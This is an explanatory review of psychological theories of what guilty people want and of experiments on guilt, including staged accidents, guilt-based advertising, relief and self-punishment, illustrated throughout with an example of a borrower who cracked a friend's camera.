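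In Walster's theory, guilty people want to do as well as possible for themselves as well as to restore equity. Scaffidi Abbate and colleagues use this to explain why people sometimes make amends at someone else's expense. For example, someone who has forgotten his sister's birthday may make time for her by cancelling evenings with his friends. He evens things up with his sister and gives up little himself, but his friends lose their evenings with him. If guilty people typically behave this way, they want to be even with the victim rather than fair to everyone concerned. Scaffidi Abbate and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that guilty people focus on the victim and may not notice what others lose when they make amends.

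### Guilt as information

According to the affect-as-information account, people often use their feelings as evidence about their situation. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore introduced the general idea in the 1980s. Applied to guilt, it means that the borrower treats her pang as evidence that she has broken a norm, provided she thinks the pang is about the camera. She then acts because she believes she has broken a norm and because she is someone who tries to follow norms. She stops being concerned when she has done what the norm requires or discovers that the feeling misled her.

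The information alone gives her no reason to act. A person who learned that she had broken a norm, and didn't care about norms, would stay where she was. So the account explains what the feeling contributes and leaves the motive to be filled in. It could be true together with any of Miller's first three desires: the pang might alert the borrower to a lens she should replace, a moral debt she should make good, or a reputation she is about to lose. It conflicts only with the view that people help in order to stop the feeling. (Ent and Baumeister mention a neighbouring theory, on which emotions work mainly as feedback that shapes later conduct.)

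The standard way to test claims of this kind is to give people another explanation for their feelings. An experimenter might tell the borrower that the coffee she drank makes many people uneasy. If she believes it, her unease is no longer evidence about the camera, and she should be less willing to pay for a lens. The relief account also predicts that she will keep her money, so this test doesn't distinguish the two accounts. She still feels bad and should still want to feel better, but she has no reason to think that buying a lens will relieve unease caused by coffee.

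A better test would supply the information without the feeling. Suppose two borrowers know how bad the damage is, how careless they were and what the norm requires, but only one feels guilty. If guilt affects behaviour only by providing information, they should pay the same. If the guilty one pays more, guilt must also affect behaviour in another way. The account also has a limit, because someone holding a cracked lens hardly needs guilt to learn what has happened. Guilt might still help her judge how seriously to take it, and in doubtful cases, such as a tactless remark that may or may not have hurt, it could be most of what she has to go on.

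### The broken camera in five situations

We can compare the accounts by putting the borrower in five situations. In the first four, we ask whether she would do more than a similar person who had broken nothing or had no particular reason to pay.

In the first situation, the borrower has not yet paid when a stranger's shopping bag splits open outside the café. In the second, her friend knows who cracked the lens, but the borrower can secretly pay the repair shop and her friend will think an insurer paid. In the third, unrelated good news has ended her guilt, although she clearly remembers what she did. In the fourth, she is leaving tomorrow for a month of absorbing work abroad and expects to forget about the camera while she is away. In the fifth, she has paid in full, and the question is whether her extra helpfulness stops.

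The table takes each account as a claim about what she wants for its own sake.

| What she wants | Helps a stranger? | Pays unseen? | Pays after good news? | Pays if escape is easy? | Stops after paying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To repair this wrong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the lens is now sound |
| To make up for wrongdoing as such | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she thinks it was enough |
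| To improve her standing | Yes | For self-respect, yes; for reputation, no | Yes, unless the news raises her standing | Yes | Yes, if she has regained it |
| To be rid of the guilty feeling | Yes, if she expects it to ease her guilt | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the feeling has gone |
| To restore the friendship | No | No | Yes | Yes, if she means to keep the friend | Yes, if her friend trusts her again |
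| To restore a fair balance (equity) | No | Yes | Yes, unless she wants balance only to end her distress | Yes | Yes, if they are now even |
| To follow the norm that guilt alerted her to (affect-as-information) | No, unless she mistakes what the feeling is about | Yes | Yes, if she has already drawn the conclusion | Yes | Yes, if she has done what the norm requires |

The last column does little to distinguish the accounts, because they all predict that she will stop. Their predictions differ when payment and reconciliation don't happen together. If she pays and her friend stays cold, she will stop if she only wanted the lens repaired, but she will keep trying if she wanted the friendship back. If her friend forgives her immediately and refuses the money, a borrower who wanted the friendship back will be satisfied, while one who wanted to repair the damage will still want to fix the lens.

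The accounts based on repairing the specific wrong and restoring a fair balance make the same predictions in all five situations. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to look at how much people pay or at what they do with advantages they did not earn. The affect-as-information account also makes these predictions, provided that the borrower has correctly worked out what her guilt is about and has already decided that she owes her friend a lens.

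Wanting to make up for wrongdoing as such cannot be told apart from wanting self-respect. An experimenter might try to separate them by raising the borrower's self-respect without any amends, for example by telling her that a child she tutors has passed an exam. If she then loses interest in doing good, she probably wanted self-respect. But the news would also cheer her up, and the relief account predicts the same loss of interest. The experimenter would therefore need to give another group good news unrelated to their merits, such as a raffle win. If the exam news reduces interest in doing good and the raffle win does not, relief is the less likely explanation.

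Helping the stranger is compatible with three of the desires: making up for wrongdoing as such, improving one's standing and relieving guilt. It does count against the idea that guilty people want only to repair what they broke. It cannot show that they want relief, although people have often read it that way. (She might also just feel sorry for him.)

The relief account differs from the others in only two columns, those for good news and easy escape, and both need care. Miller counts good moods, along with guilt and embarrassment, among the things that make people more helpful, so a cheerful borrower might pay because she is cheerful. The experimenter therefore also has to give the good news to people who have broken nothing. In an invented example, 70 per cent of guilty people and 30 per cent of innocent people agree to help with a task, and after good news both figures are 50 per cent.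 Guilt makes a difference of 40 points before the news and none after it, as the relief account predicts, even though half of the guilty people still help.

Luther thought that people who no longer had to worry about their guilt would be free to serve their neighbours spontaneously. On that view, taking away guilt could increase helping for reasons unrelated to good moods.

The trip abroad offers an escape only if the borrower expects her guilt to fade while she is away. If she expects it to last, paying today is her best hope of relief, so the relief account predicts that she will pay. Even if she expects the trip to relieve her guilt, the result may be hard to interpret because the trip, like other ways of relieving guilt, may also make the damage seem slight.

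### When several accounts are true

More than one of these accounts can be right. Some people may mostly want relief and others to put things right. The same person may want relief at night and think mostly about her friend the next morning. One desire may also serve another. For example, a borrower may want the friendship back because she expects to keep feeling guilty until she has it. The relationship account then correctly describes her immediate aim, and the relief account describes her underlying aim.

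This makes the results of a test harder to interpret. A test might involve 100 borrowers in each of two towns, all of whom have cracked a friend's lens, and record whether they offer the friend anything. Researchers could give the borrowers good news, which removes the guilty feeling and with it any desire for relief, or have an insurer provide a new lens, which removes any desire to repair the damage.

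In the first town, 40 people want only relief, 40 want only to repair the damage, and 20 do not care. In the second town, 20 people again do not care, but the other 80 all have both desires. For 40 of them either desire is enough to prompt an offer, and for the remaining 40 it takes both together. The totals come out like this in each town:

| Interference | People who make an offer |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
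| Good news | 40 |
| New lens from the insurer | 40 |
| Good news and a new lens | 0 |

The totals are identical, although everyone who makes an offer in the second town has mixed motives and nobody in the first town does. However large the sample, the experimenter would have to observe the same people under good news alone and under a new lens alone to tell the towns apart. Each person willing to make an offer in the first town would stop in one condition and carry on in the other, while in the second town half would stop in both and half in neither. But it is hard to make someone believe twice in one month that she has broken a friend's camera, and she may be warier or feel guiltier the second time.

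Averages can mislead even more when either desire alone is enough to make everyone offer amends. Good news alone would then have no effect on offers, and neither would a new lens alone. An experimenter who tried only one of them might wrongly conclude that the desire it removed played no part. Amends that continue after good news show only that people did not need the desire for relief to make them, so relief may still have been a motive.

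Mixed motives also change what can refute an account. A single well-run experiment could refute the claim that all guilty people want only relief, if the participants made full amends without needing any relief. Hardly any result could refute the claim that some guilty people sometimes want relief, and that claim is little help in predicting what the next borrower will do. An account that allows for exceptions has to specify who has which desire, and when. For example, people might want the friendship back when they have hurt a friend, but want only relief when they have hurt a stranger. Good news should then reduce amends to strangers a great deal and amends to friends hardly at all. If it reduced both by the same amount, this account would be wrong.

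## Experiments that make people feel guilty

All the theories of what guilty people want depend on the assumption that guilt changes what they do. Psychologists have tested this assumption by making people feel guilty, mostly by staging an accident or a misdeed, asking them to remember something they feel guilty about, or using a rigged game or a reproachful message. All these procedures change other things besides guilt, any of which might affect how people behave afterwards.

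### Three ways of inducing guilt

In a staged transgression, participants seem to cause harm during the experiment. *Effects of positive and negative requests on compliance following transgression* (1974) lists methods that researchers had used. Participants destroyed a machine, muddled a graduate student's index cards, made another person lose some green stamps (which shoppers collected and exchanged for goods), told a lie or gave someone electric shocks. Somebody then asks the participants for help, and the experimenter compares their answers with those of people who did no harm. The harm seems real and happened only minutes ago, so participants have good reason to feel guilty. But they have also seen someone in trouble and may feel sorry for that person. They may also be embarrassed or want to regain the good opinion of whoever saw them do it.

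Recall avoids some of these problems. Participants spend several minutes writing about a time when they felt guilty, while a control group writes about something neutral, such as the layout of the room. They then make a decision unrelated to the old wrong, so the victim is not there to be pitied and nobody present knows what they did. However, people who remember a guilty episode tend to remember other feelings along with it, as Kedia and Hilton found with regretted actions. Participants also choose their own memories, so one may write about a forgotten birthday and another about an affair. An experimenter who asks only for a guilty memory does not control whether participants also remember being forgiven, which can affect how they behave. In *Catholic guilt?*, McKay, Herold and Whitehouse asked Catholics to remember committing a sin and being absolved of it, and found that remembering confession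 made people more generous.

A rigged game gives more control to the experimenter, who can tell participants that their poor performance has cost a partner some money, and tell the control group that the partner lost the same amount for another reason. But participants who hear they performed badly may feel incompetent as well as guilty, or may think it fair to share their winnings. Messages such as charity advertisements have a different drawback because they combine guilt with information and pressure. An advertisement may tell readers that a child is starving, how little it would cost to feed him and what they ought to do, so they could donate because of the information alone.

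Experimenters can separate the effects of guilt from those of some competing emotions by inducing each emotion in a different group. In *Cross-Domain Effects of Guilt on Desire for Self-Improvement Products*, Allard and White compared guilt with shame, embarrassment, sadness and envy. Only guilt increased people's preference for products that promised to improve them, and only when they were choosing for themselves rather than others and believed that people can change. A generally bad mood is therefore unlikely to explain the effect. These choices neither repaired the original wrong nor helped anyone else, so an experiment that measures only helping would miss them, as it would miss self-punishment.

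### Electric shocks and a broken camera

In 1969 Carlsmith and Gross published two experiments in which participants played a teacher. When the learner made a mistake, the teacher gave him what was supposed to be an electric shock. Afterwards somebody asked the participants to make phone calls for a campaign to save the redwoods. In both experiments, people who thought they had hurt the learner were more willing to make the calls than people who did not think so.

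Phoning strangers about trees does not undo an electric shock, so the result seems to count against the view that guilty people want only to repair the specific wrong. But Chilenski, who classifies both experiments as cases of people helping their victim, suggests that participants may still have seen the calls as a way of making amends to the victim. He also points out that Carlsmith and Gross recorded only whether people agreed to make the calls.

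Participants may not have felt very guilty, since they were following an experimenter's instructions. When Brock and Buss used the same procedure in 1964 and asked people how guilty they felt, the average answer was below the neutral point of the scale. But Katz, Glass and Cohen found in 1973 that people reported more guilt after giving stronger shocks. The procedure probably makes some people feel guilty, but perhaps not enough to explain a large change in behaviour.

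In 1972, Regan, Williams and Sparling ran an experiment in a shopping centre. A man asked women to take his photograph, and some of them believed they had broken his camera. The women then came across a stranger with an open bag, who was also working with the experimenters. Graton and Mailliez (2019) report in *A Theory of Guilt Appeals* that the women who thought they had broken the camera were more likely to tell the stranger about the bag.

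This is better evidence than a promise to make phone calls, because the women actually helped, nobody had asked them to, and the person they helped had no visible connection with the man whose camera they had damaged. Chilenski reviewed nineteen experiments commonly cited as evidence for guilt, and considered this one of only two that tested the idea reasonably exactly. But the researchers inferred guilt from the broken camera and the help that followed, without asking the women whether they felt guilty. Someone who has just broken a stranger's camera may also be embarrassed, or eager to prove that she is not careless. She may also be more alert to other people's belongings, and notice an open bag that she would otherwise have walked past.

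The other experiment Chilenski singled out was by Freedman, Wallington and Bless in 1967. An accomplice told participants about a test they were going to take, and they then lied to the experimenter by denying they knew about it. Liars were more willing to volunteer for further experiments. But when Wallington used the same procedure in 1973 and asked people about their mood, those who had lied reported no more sadness and judged themselves no more harshly than those who had not. Chilenski and three colleagues repeated the experiment in 1976 and found that lying made no difference to how many people volunteered. People agreed more often when the request came from the original experimenter than when it came from a substitute who had just walked in. Neither lying nor who made the request affected how many of the volunteers turned up.

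Other experiments also suggest that people care who is watching. In *Interpersonal Determinants Of Helping And The Transgression-compliance Relationship*, 63 people were in the room when an accomplice spilled a box of computer cards. They were more willing to volunteer for an unrelated experiment when they had to answer publicly than when they could answer anonymously. When they answered publicly, they were also more willing if the accomplice had owned up to the spill. In *Prosocial Behavior Following Transgression*, 51 students lied about having had a tip-off before a test, and the experimenter told half of them that she had found out and excused them. Whether this affected their willingness to volunteer depended on whether they answered publicly. An experiment in which the victim or experimenter asks for help face to face therefore probably measures concern for reputation as well, though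 these results do not rule out guilt.

People may also comply after a transgression to restore their self-esteem. McMillen and Austin found that people who had transgressed complied less with a request if they had received positive feedback in the meantime. *Effects of positive and negative requests on compliance following transgression* reports that transgressors were more willing than other people to do something socially desirable but no more willing to comply with a negative request, so they had not simply become more obedient. Both results fit the self-esteem explanation. But a desire for relief could explain them equally well, because praise also cheers people up and a guilty person has little reason to expect relief from doing something undesirable.

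### When the help has nothing to do with the harm

In 1973, Noel tested whether guilt makes people more helpful in general, even when helping does nothing for the victim. Noel led participants to believe that they had freely chosen to give someone false and insulting feedback about an interview. They felt bad and thought they had harmed the other person, but they were no more willing than others to phone people for an anti-pollution campaign or to record readings for a blind student. The request came from someone with no connection to the victim or, as far as the participants knew, to the experimenter.

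Heilman, Hodgson and Hornstein studied what people do when they can limit the damage from an accident. When a participant sat down at a table, its drop leaf collapsed and another researcher's photographic slides fell on the floor. Participants could read in nearby notes how important the slides were and whether the damage could still be repaired if somebody reported it quickly. They were alone and believed they could leave without anyone knowing who had done it. More of them reported the accident when the damage was serious, and reports of serious damage were more common when it could be repaired. But those who reported it did not also offer to help the same researcher with an unrelated project. This pattern fits a desire to repair the specific wrong better than a desire to make up for wrongdoing in general.

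Chilenski's own experiment, with 44 participants, had a similar result. Each participant gave an accomplice anagrams to solve and took dimes out of her pay when she failed. Later, either the accomplice or a stranger asked for help with a task that would win back lost money. Participants helped more when they could make up for a loss they had caused. The experiment found no effect of guilt or sense of responsibility on how much they helped, but with only eleven people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate effect of either. It also doesn't show that participants helped more because they could repair the loss, since they had already met the victim but not the stranger, and people may find it harder to refuse someone they have met.

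Dempsey and Mann (2017), in *Guilt, Shame, Sympathy, and Prosocial Behavior*, tried to reproduce the older findings with 202 students, of whom they kept 195. They warned the students that the computers were old and might fail if anyone pressed the keys too quickly. Some computers then showed the blue screen of a serious crash. The crash was meant to make students feel guilty if they were alone, ashamed if their roommate was present, and sympathetic if they saw it happen to their roommate's computer. A research assistant later mentioned that a professor needed people to fill in another short questionnaire.

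The crash hardly affected how guilty the students felt. On a scale from 1 to 5, average guilt was 1.74 among those who were alone when their computer crashed and 1.59 among those whose computer worked. Dempsey and Mann suspect that the warning gave students an excuse, since nobody is to blame when an old machine breaks down. In the guilt group, 48 per cent filled in the extra questionnaire, compared with 32 per cent of the control group, but the differences among the four groups were not statistically significant.

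That is weak evidence against an effect of guilt, because the students did not feel guilty. It is also weak evidence that breaking a computer makes no difference to helping, because with 46 and 41 people in the two groups, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points fewer helpers to about 36 more. If the extra 16 points were real, guilt would not easily explain them, since helping would have risen while guilt barely changed. Most early researchers would have missed this possibility, because they counted the helpers and assumed that participants felt guilty.

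### Guilt in repeated games

Ketelaar and Au (2003) studied guilt using social dilemma games, in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all are selfish. In one of their two experiments, participants made to feel guilty about something unrelated to the game cooperated more than a control group. According to Graton and Mailliez, this is evidence against the view that guilt is only about restoring the relationship with the victim, because the cooperation benefited someone else.

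In the other experiment, the guilt came from how participants had treated a partner in the game itself, and they played again a week later. Those who had felt guilty about behaving selfishly cooperated more when they played again. The feeling is unlikely to have lasted all week. Guilty participants may have resolved to behave better, or the second game may have reminded them of the first and revived the guilt. Either way, the result is interesting for a process model because most experimenters record only what people do within minutes of feeling guilty.

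In the follow-up, the experimenters could not randomly assign who would feel guilty about a selfish choice. People who feel bad after exploiting a partner may be more cooperative by temperament than people who don't, and they might have been more generous a week later even without the guilt. The experiment with unrelated guilt handles this problem better, because a comparison between groups doesn't depend on who happened to feel bad. Together, the two experiments are more convincing than the follow-up alone.

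Graton and Mailliez add that guilt affected participants who tended to be selfish but not those already inclined to cooperate. They think that guilt draws people's attention to ways of making amends, and that cooperative people do not need this help. A simpler explanation may be that someone who already cooperates in nearly every round has little room to cooperate more, so any effect of guilt on her may not show up in the game. An experimenter could check this by giving cooperative people a more expensive way to be generous.

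### Who gains from guilt and who pays

Cryder, Springer and Morewedge (2012) found in five experiments that guilt made people give more only when the person they had wronged was present and could notice what they gave.

This seems to conflict with the broken-camera study, in which a stranger benefited. Allard and White suggest that people tend to address the source of their guilt directly when they can, but may look for other ways to feel better or become better when they cannot. This might reconcile the two results, since the woman with the camera might have kept an eye on a stranger's bag because she had no good way to compensate the photographer. To test this, researchers would have to let some guilty people make amends, stop others from doing so, and then give both groups the chance to help a stranger. The explanation does not account for Noel's participants, who felt bad and could do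 nothing for their victim, yet were no more helpful than anyone else.

Guilty people's need for the victim to notice suggests that they want to restore a relationship or a reputation. A desire only to repair the damage is hard to reconcile with this need, because money is worth the same to someone who does not know where it came from. People who mainly want relief could also behave this way, if they feel better only when the victim shows that she has noticed.

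In one experiment by De Hooge and colleagues (2011), participants divided money for birthday gifts among several people. Those who felt guilty towards one of these people spent more on that person and less on the others. When participants could also keep some of the money, guilt did not make them keep less. The extra money for the victim came from the other people's gifts, so someone watching only the guilty person and the victim would have seen only generosity.

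Scaffidi Abbate and colleagues repeated this experiment in Palermo with 30 students, 15 in each group. Each participant sat opposite a partner, and both pressed the keys for letters that flashed up on a screen. In the second round, each played to win three lottery tickets for the other, but the partner did not get any. The experimenters told participants in the guilt group that this was because they had performed badly, and told those in the control group that their partner had. Average guilt was 5.60 out of 7 in the guilt group and 2.73 in the control group. Each participant then divided six tickets among themselves, the partner and a third player who had not taken part in the task. The other two players were both working with the experimenters and supposedly did not know how many tickets there were.

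The guilt group gave more tickets to the partner and fewer to the third player, with no statistically significant difference in how many they kept. There were always six tickets, so the partner's gain had to come from the third player, the participants themselves, or both. The sample was small, so it is uncertain how much came from each. The partner's gain was about 1.3 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 2. The study could have missed a difference as large as a whole standard deviation in what participants kept. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the third player lost out, but the study doesn't establish that guilty participants gave up nothing.

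The control group causes another difficulty. Both groups believed that the partner had missed out on three tickets, which is an improvement on experiments that compare people who have broken something with people who have broken nothing. But in the control group, the partner had lost the tickets through his own mistake. Participants might decide, without feeling guilty, that someone who loses tickets through another person's mistake deserves more than someone who loses them through his own, and this would produce the same result. Adding a third group, in which the partner loses the tickets through a computer fault, could separate the two explanations.

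In a second experiment, with 60 students in four groups of 15, Scaffidi Abbate and colleagues tried to protect the third player by making participants care about her. Some students read a handwritten note from her, signed Antonella, about feeling low after her long-term boyfriend had left her, and imagined how she felt. Guilt again reduced Antonella's share among students who had not read the note, but did not significantly reduce it among those who had. Guilty students who had read the note also kept fewer tickets for themselves than the other students who had read it. The partner gained from guilt whether or not students had read the note.

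The evidence that the note protected Antonella is fairly strong (*F* = 10.70, *p* = 0.002), but the evidence that it shifted the cost to the guilty students is weaker. Scaffidi Abbate and colleagues tested whether guilt affected what students kept more after the note than without it, and report an interaction with *F* = 3.70 and *p* = 0.05. With 60 people, that *F* gives a *p* of about 0.06, just outside the usual limit for statistical significance.

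If these results hold up, guilty people are not indifferent to third parties, since a short note changed how they treated one. Whose resources are used for compensation also matters to anyone who wants to copy guilt in a machine. A rule such as "compensate the person you harmed" doesn't specify this, and people in these experiments tended to use someone else's resources.

### Guilt in advertising and charity appeals

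Advertisers and charities use guilt too. Graton and Mailliez describe a picture of a woman lying in a desert with a stylish handbag. The caption gives the price of the bag as €32 and a week's food as €4. Such a guilt appeal usually tries to make people feel guilty and offers them something to do about it. For example, Coulter and Pinto showed people an advertisement about mothers who neglected their children's teeth, followed by a suggestion to buy dental floss. People who felt guiltier were more inclined to buy it.

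Meta-analyses combine the results of many such experiments. Daniel O'Keefe's *Guilt and Social Influence* (2000) reports two. One pooled experiments in which people had done something wrong and then received a request, and the other pooled five experiments that compared more and less explicit guilt appeals. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (2016) combined 47 results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Guilt on Health-Related Attitudes and Intentions* (2018) focused on health. *When guilt works* (2023), by Peng, Huang and colleagues, is the most comprehensive analysis of guilt appeals. It combined 26 studies with 7,512 participants and included only studies with an emotionally neutral control group.

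Most of these reviews report a correlation, which is zero if guilt makes no difference. The last column of the table converts each correlation into an approximate difference, in standard deviations, between two groups of equal size.

| Review | Comparison | Pooled result | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guilt and Social Influence* | People who had done wrong and people who had not | 0.28 | 0.58 |
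| *Guilt and Social Influence* | More and less explicit guilt appeals | −0.26 | −0.54 |
| *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* | Compliance with and without induced guilt | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Guilt on Health-Related Attitudes and Intentions* | Guilt and responses to health messages | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| Peng and colleagues | Guilt appeals and neutral controls | 0.19 (already in standard deviations) | 0.19 |

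People who have done something wrong are moderately more likely to comply with a request, and the two reviews of this effect report similar estimates of its size. Peng and colleagues object that both reviews assumed guilt makes transgressors comply, when the reason may be something else. Pooling a hundred experiments like the broken-camera study would give a precise estimate of the effect of breaking a camera, but would not show whether the women felt guilty.

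Guilt appeals have a much smaller effect on average, which Peng and colleagues estimate at 0.19. They think the large estimate for health messages is unreliable because some of the studies behind it manipulated things that were never meant to cause guilt. Their own estimate would have been 0.24 if they had not removed two very large effects, both from Allard and White's experiments. It also combines several kinds of outcome, including how guilty people said they felt, so it does not measure the effect on behaviour alone.

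The effects differ widely between studies. Peng and colleagues estimate the variance of the true effects at 0.24, a standard deviation of about 0.49. If the effects are normally distributed around the average of 0.19, about 95 per cent of them lie between −0.8 and 1.2, and about a third are below zero. A charity that knows only the average therefore cannot be confident that its next guilt appeal will work, and has some reason to fear it will do harm.

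### When guilt appeals backfire

In O'Keefe's smaller analysis, the more explicit appeals were less persuasive. A common explanation is that a little guilt persuades and too much puts people off. Coulter and Pinto described this as an upside-down U, in which moderate guilt works best. Another explanation is reactance, the psychologist Jack Brehm's term for the urge to resist when somebody seems to be limiting one's freedom. Someone who feels that an advertisement is bullying her may refuse to give precisely because it told her to. Graton and colleagues found that guilty people responded well to a message that hinted at how they could make amends, but tended to do the opposite of what it asked when the message was blunt. (Graton and Mailliez explain this by what guilt makes people attend to.)

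The 2021 meta-analysis *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* casts doubt on the idea that there is an ideal amount of guilt. Stronger appeals did make people feel guiltier, with a correlation of 0.29, but the amount of guilt they aroused had no linear or curved relationship with how persuasive they were. Guilt appeals also made people angry, with a correlation of 0.24 in the eight experiments that measured it. Anger may cancel out the persuasive effect of guilt, which would explain why a blunt appeal can make people feel very guilty without persuading them.

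Guilt could still affect persuasion despite the meta-analysis's results. The meta-analysis compares whole experiments, which differ in their topics, audiences and requests. Within each experiment, the people who felt guiltiest might still have been the most likely to give. With only about two dozen experiments, the meta-analysis could also easily miss a modest curved relationship between guilt and persuasion.

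According to Washington State University's *Guilt not as persuasive if directly tied to personal responsibility*, Peng and colleagues found that appeals worked better when they called on a general wish to improve society, and could backfire when they blamed the reader directly for someone's suffering. This is surprising if guilt appeals work by making people feel guilty, since responsibility is one of the usual causes of guilt. Perhaps people who feel accused defend themselves, as the borrower might if her friend shouted at her about the camera. Or the gentler appeals may work mainly through compassion or a sense of civic duty rather than guilt.

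Empathy is especially hard to separate from guilt in such messages. Scientific American's *Guilt-Tripping for the Public Good Often Achieves Its Intended Result* reports an online experiment in which 257 students read appeals to use fewer plastic bags. Some of them imagined being an animal that had swallowed one. Students who felt more empathy also felt guiltier, and those who felt guiltier were more inclined to cut down on bags. But the experimenters randomly assigned only the messages, so concern for the animals might have caused both the guilt and the inclination to use fewer bags.

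The best of these experiments are good evidence that guilt can make people more generous, particularly towards a victim who will notice. They do not show why, because the experimenters did not alter the guilt between inducing it and recording the behaviour. In the Palermo experiment, for instance, a student might have given her partner an extra ticket to repay him or to stop feeling bad, and the experimenters would have counted the same number of tickets either way.

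## Experiments on what happens between guilt and action

A few researchers have tried the simplest test of the relief account, which is to make guilty people feel better before they have a chance to help. Others have prevented guilty people from making amends, or have measured attention and brain activity before people act.

### Relieving guilt before the chance to help

Cialdini, Darby and Vincent tested their negative state relief account in 1973. Some participants caused an accident that harmed another student's work, or saw it happen. Some of these participants received praise or a little money before anyone asked for their help. Participants who had caused or seen the accident helped more than those who had done neither, but praise or money removed the difference.

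McMillen and Austin's similar result with positive feedback could mean that praise restored participants' self-esteem. A little money is unlikely to do that, so its effect is better evidence for relief. But the money also affected people who had only watched and had no reason to feel guilty. It may have improved a generally low mood or distracted everyone from the accident. If the borrower finds a £20 note in the street, she may offer her friend less because she feels better or because she has briefly stopped thinking about the lens. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by reminding her of the lens after she finds the money.

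Confession might also relieve guilt. In 1975 Harris, Benson and Hall reported that Catholics gave more to a charity collector on their way into confession than on their way out. The relief account predicts this, but people on their way out may also have felt that they had already done enough good that day. McKay and colleagues found that Catholics became more generous when they remembered being absolved, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result. Remembering absolution may remind people of their religious obligations as well as relieve their guilt.

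Levontin and Yom-Tov (2017), in *Negative Self-Disclosure on the Web*, studied confessions on Yahoo Answers, a website where people ask strangers questions. They found 437 questions from people who felt guilty, for example about eating four chocolate biscuits while on a diet. Judges rated 448 of the replies from 1 to 7 for how much guilt they would relieve. With each extra point, the odds that the asker would choose a reply as the best rose by about 60 per cent. The rating made no significant difference to which replies other users preferred, so the reassuring replies were probably not just better written or more useful.

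Levontin and Yom-Tov also recorded how soon the people who had confessed answered somebody else's question, which they counted as helping. Each extra point of relief lowered the rate of answering by about 11 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: roughly 21 per cent to almost zero). The *p*-value was 0.049, but it rose to 0.077 without adjustment for whether the person had chosen the reply as the best.

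This is weak evidence even apart from the *p*-value. The analysis counted each reply separately even though some people received several, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Nobody asked these people how guilty they felt before or after reading a reply. Strangers can reassure someone who ate biscuits more easily than someone who cheated on her husband, so people who received comforting replies may have felt less guilty to begin with. Or they may have left the website because they had got what they wanted.

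In the best-known experiment on relief, Zhong and Liljenquist (2006) asked students to describe something unethical they had done, then had some of them clean their hands with an antiseptic wipe. When asked for unpaid help with another student's research, 41 per cent of those who had cleaned their hands volunteered, compared with 74 per cent of those who had not. Fayard and colleagues (2009) and Gámez and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment and did not find the effect. Earp and colleagues (2014) tried three times to reproduce a companion finding, that copying out a story about an unethical act makes people want cleaning products, and failed each time. The washing studies therefore give no good reason to think that relief reduces helping. The experiment with praise and money is better evidence, but it does not show that the relief was from guilt in particular.

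### Self-punishment when repair is impossible

Nelissen and Zeelenberg (2009) studied people who felt guilty and had no way to make amends. In one study, participants who imagined being in this position denied themselves something pleasant. In another, participants who learned that their lack of effort had cost a partner money penalised themselves financially in a later round. "Self-punishment did not occur if people had an opportunity for compensating the victim", they write, as quoted in Pacific Standard's *I Am Forever in Your Debt*. They call this self-punishment the Dobby effect, after the Harry Potter house-elf who hurts himself when he thinks he has done wrong.

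Giving up a trip does nothing to repair the lens, so someone who wants only to repair it has no reason to give up the trip, but someone who wants to make up for wrongdoing as such might think that suffering counts. Self-punishment is harder for the relief account to explain, because it is odd for a person who wants to feel better to choose something unpleasant. Allard and White cite studies linking guilt to binge eating and shopping, which seem more obvious ways to feel better. The relief account can explain self-punishment only if pain reduces guilt in a way that pleasure does not.

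Some evidence suggests that pain reduces guilt. Bastian and colleagues (2011) asked people to write about rejecting someone or about an ordinary encounter, and then to hold a hand in ice water. According to Discover Magazine, those who had written about rejecting someone kept their hand in for longer and reported more pain. Afterwards they felt less than half as guilty as people who had put a hand in warm water. The warm-water comparison matters because guilt may fade within minutes anyway. But ice water is also distracting, which may make it hard to dwell on having rejected someone.

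GoodTherapy's *Guilt May Fuel the Impulse to Injure Oneself* describes how Inbar's experiment compared guilt with sadness. Forty-six students recalled a guilty, sad or neutral event and received a set of electric shocks. They could then make the next five sets stronger or weaker. Only the guilty students made them stronger, and they felt less guilty afterwards. This suggests they weren't simply using pain to distract themselves from unhappiness, because the sad students should then have done the same. But each group had only about fifteen students, and all of them received shocks, so the guilt may have faded for reasons other than the pain. Inbar also didn't test shame, which people often feel together with guilt and which might equally make them want to suffer.

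Nelissen has suggested that self-punishment shows the victim that the guilty person is sorry when there is no less painful way to show it. This fits the relationship account and implies that people will punish themselves more when the victim can see them. It does not obviously explain why people keep a hand in ice water when the person they rejected is somewhere else. They may have learned as children that suffering earns forgiveness, and still act on this when nobody is there to forgive them.

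People who cannot make amends may also try to become better people. Allard and White argue that guilt creates a general desire for self-improvement, which in turn leads people to prefer products that promise to improve them. They found that this preference depends on believing that people can change, which fits their account because someone who thinks her character is fixed has no use for such products, even if she feels guilty. This finding is stronger evidence than a correlation between guilt and a wish to improve, though people who think character is fixed may also differ from others in other ways.

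How a person responds to guilt therefore depends partly on what she is able to do. In a process model, a rule that always turns guilt into compensation produces no response when compensation is impossible, and a rule that requires only that a person reduce her guilt could lead her to hurt herself.

### The dynamic model of guilt

Some psychologists see guilt mainly as a punishment that discourages people from repeating what they did, while others see it mainly as a motive for putting things right. In *A Dynamic Model of Guilt* (2007), Amodio, Devine and Harmon-Jones propose that it acts first as a punishment and then as a motive. In their model, guilt initially reduces approach motivation, the readiness to move towards things and act on them, then increases it when an opportunity for reparation appears. The borrower would at first go quiet and avoid touching her friend's belongings, then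 reach for her phone when someone mentioned a repair shop.

To test the model, the experimenters recorded electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). Earlier research had linked approach motivation to greater activity in the left front of the brain than in the right front. The textbook chapter *Negative Self-Conscious Emotions* describes the procedure. White women looked at photographs of White, Asian and Black faces during the recording. The experimenters then showed them false graphs indicating that they had responded negatively to the Black faces. The women sat still for two minutes while the recording continued, and rated their emotions. Finally, they rated how much various magazine articles interested them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *My Bad! Why We Feel Guilt in the First Place*, three of the headlines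 concerned prejudice, including "10 ways to reduce prejudice in everyday life".

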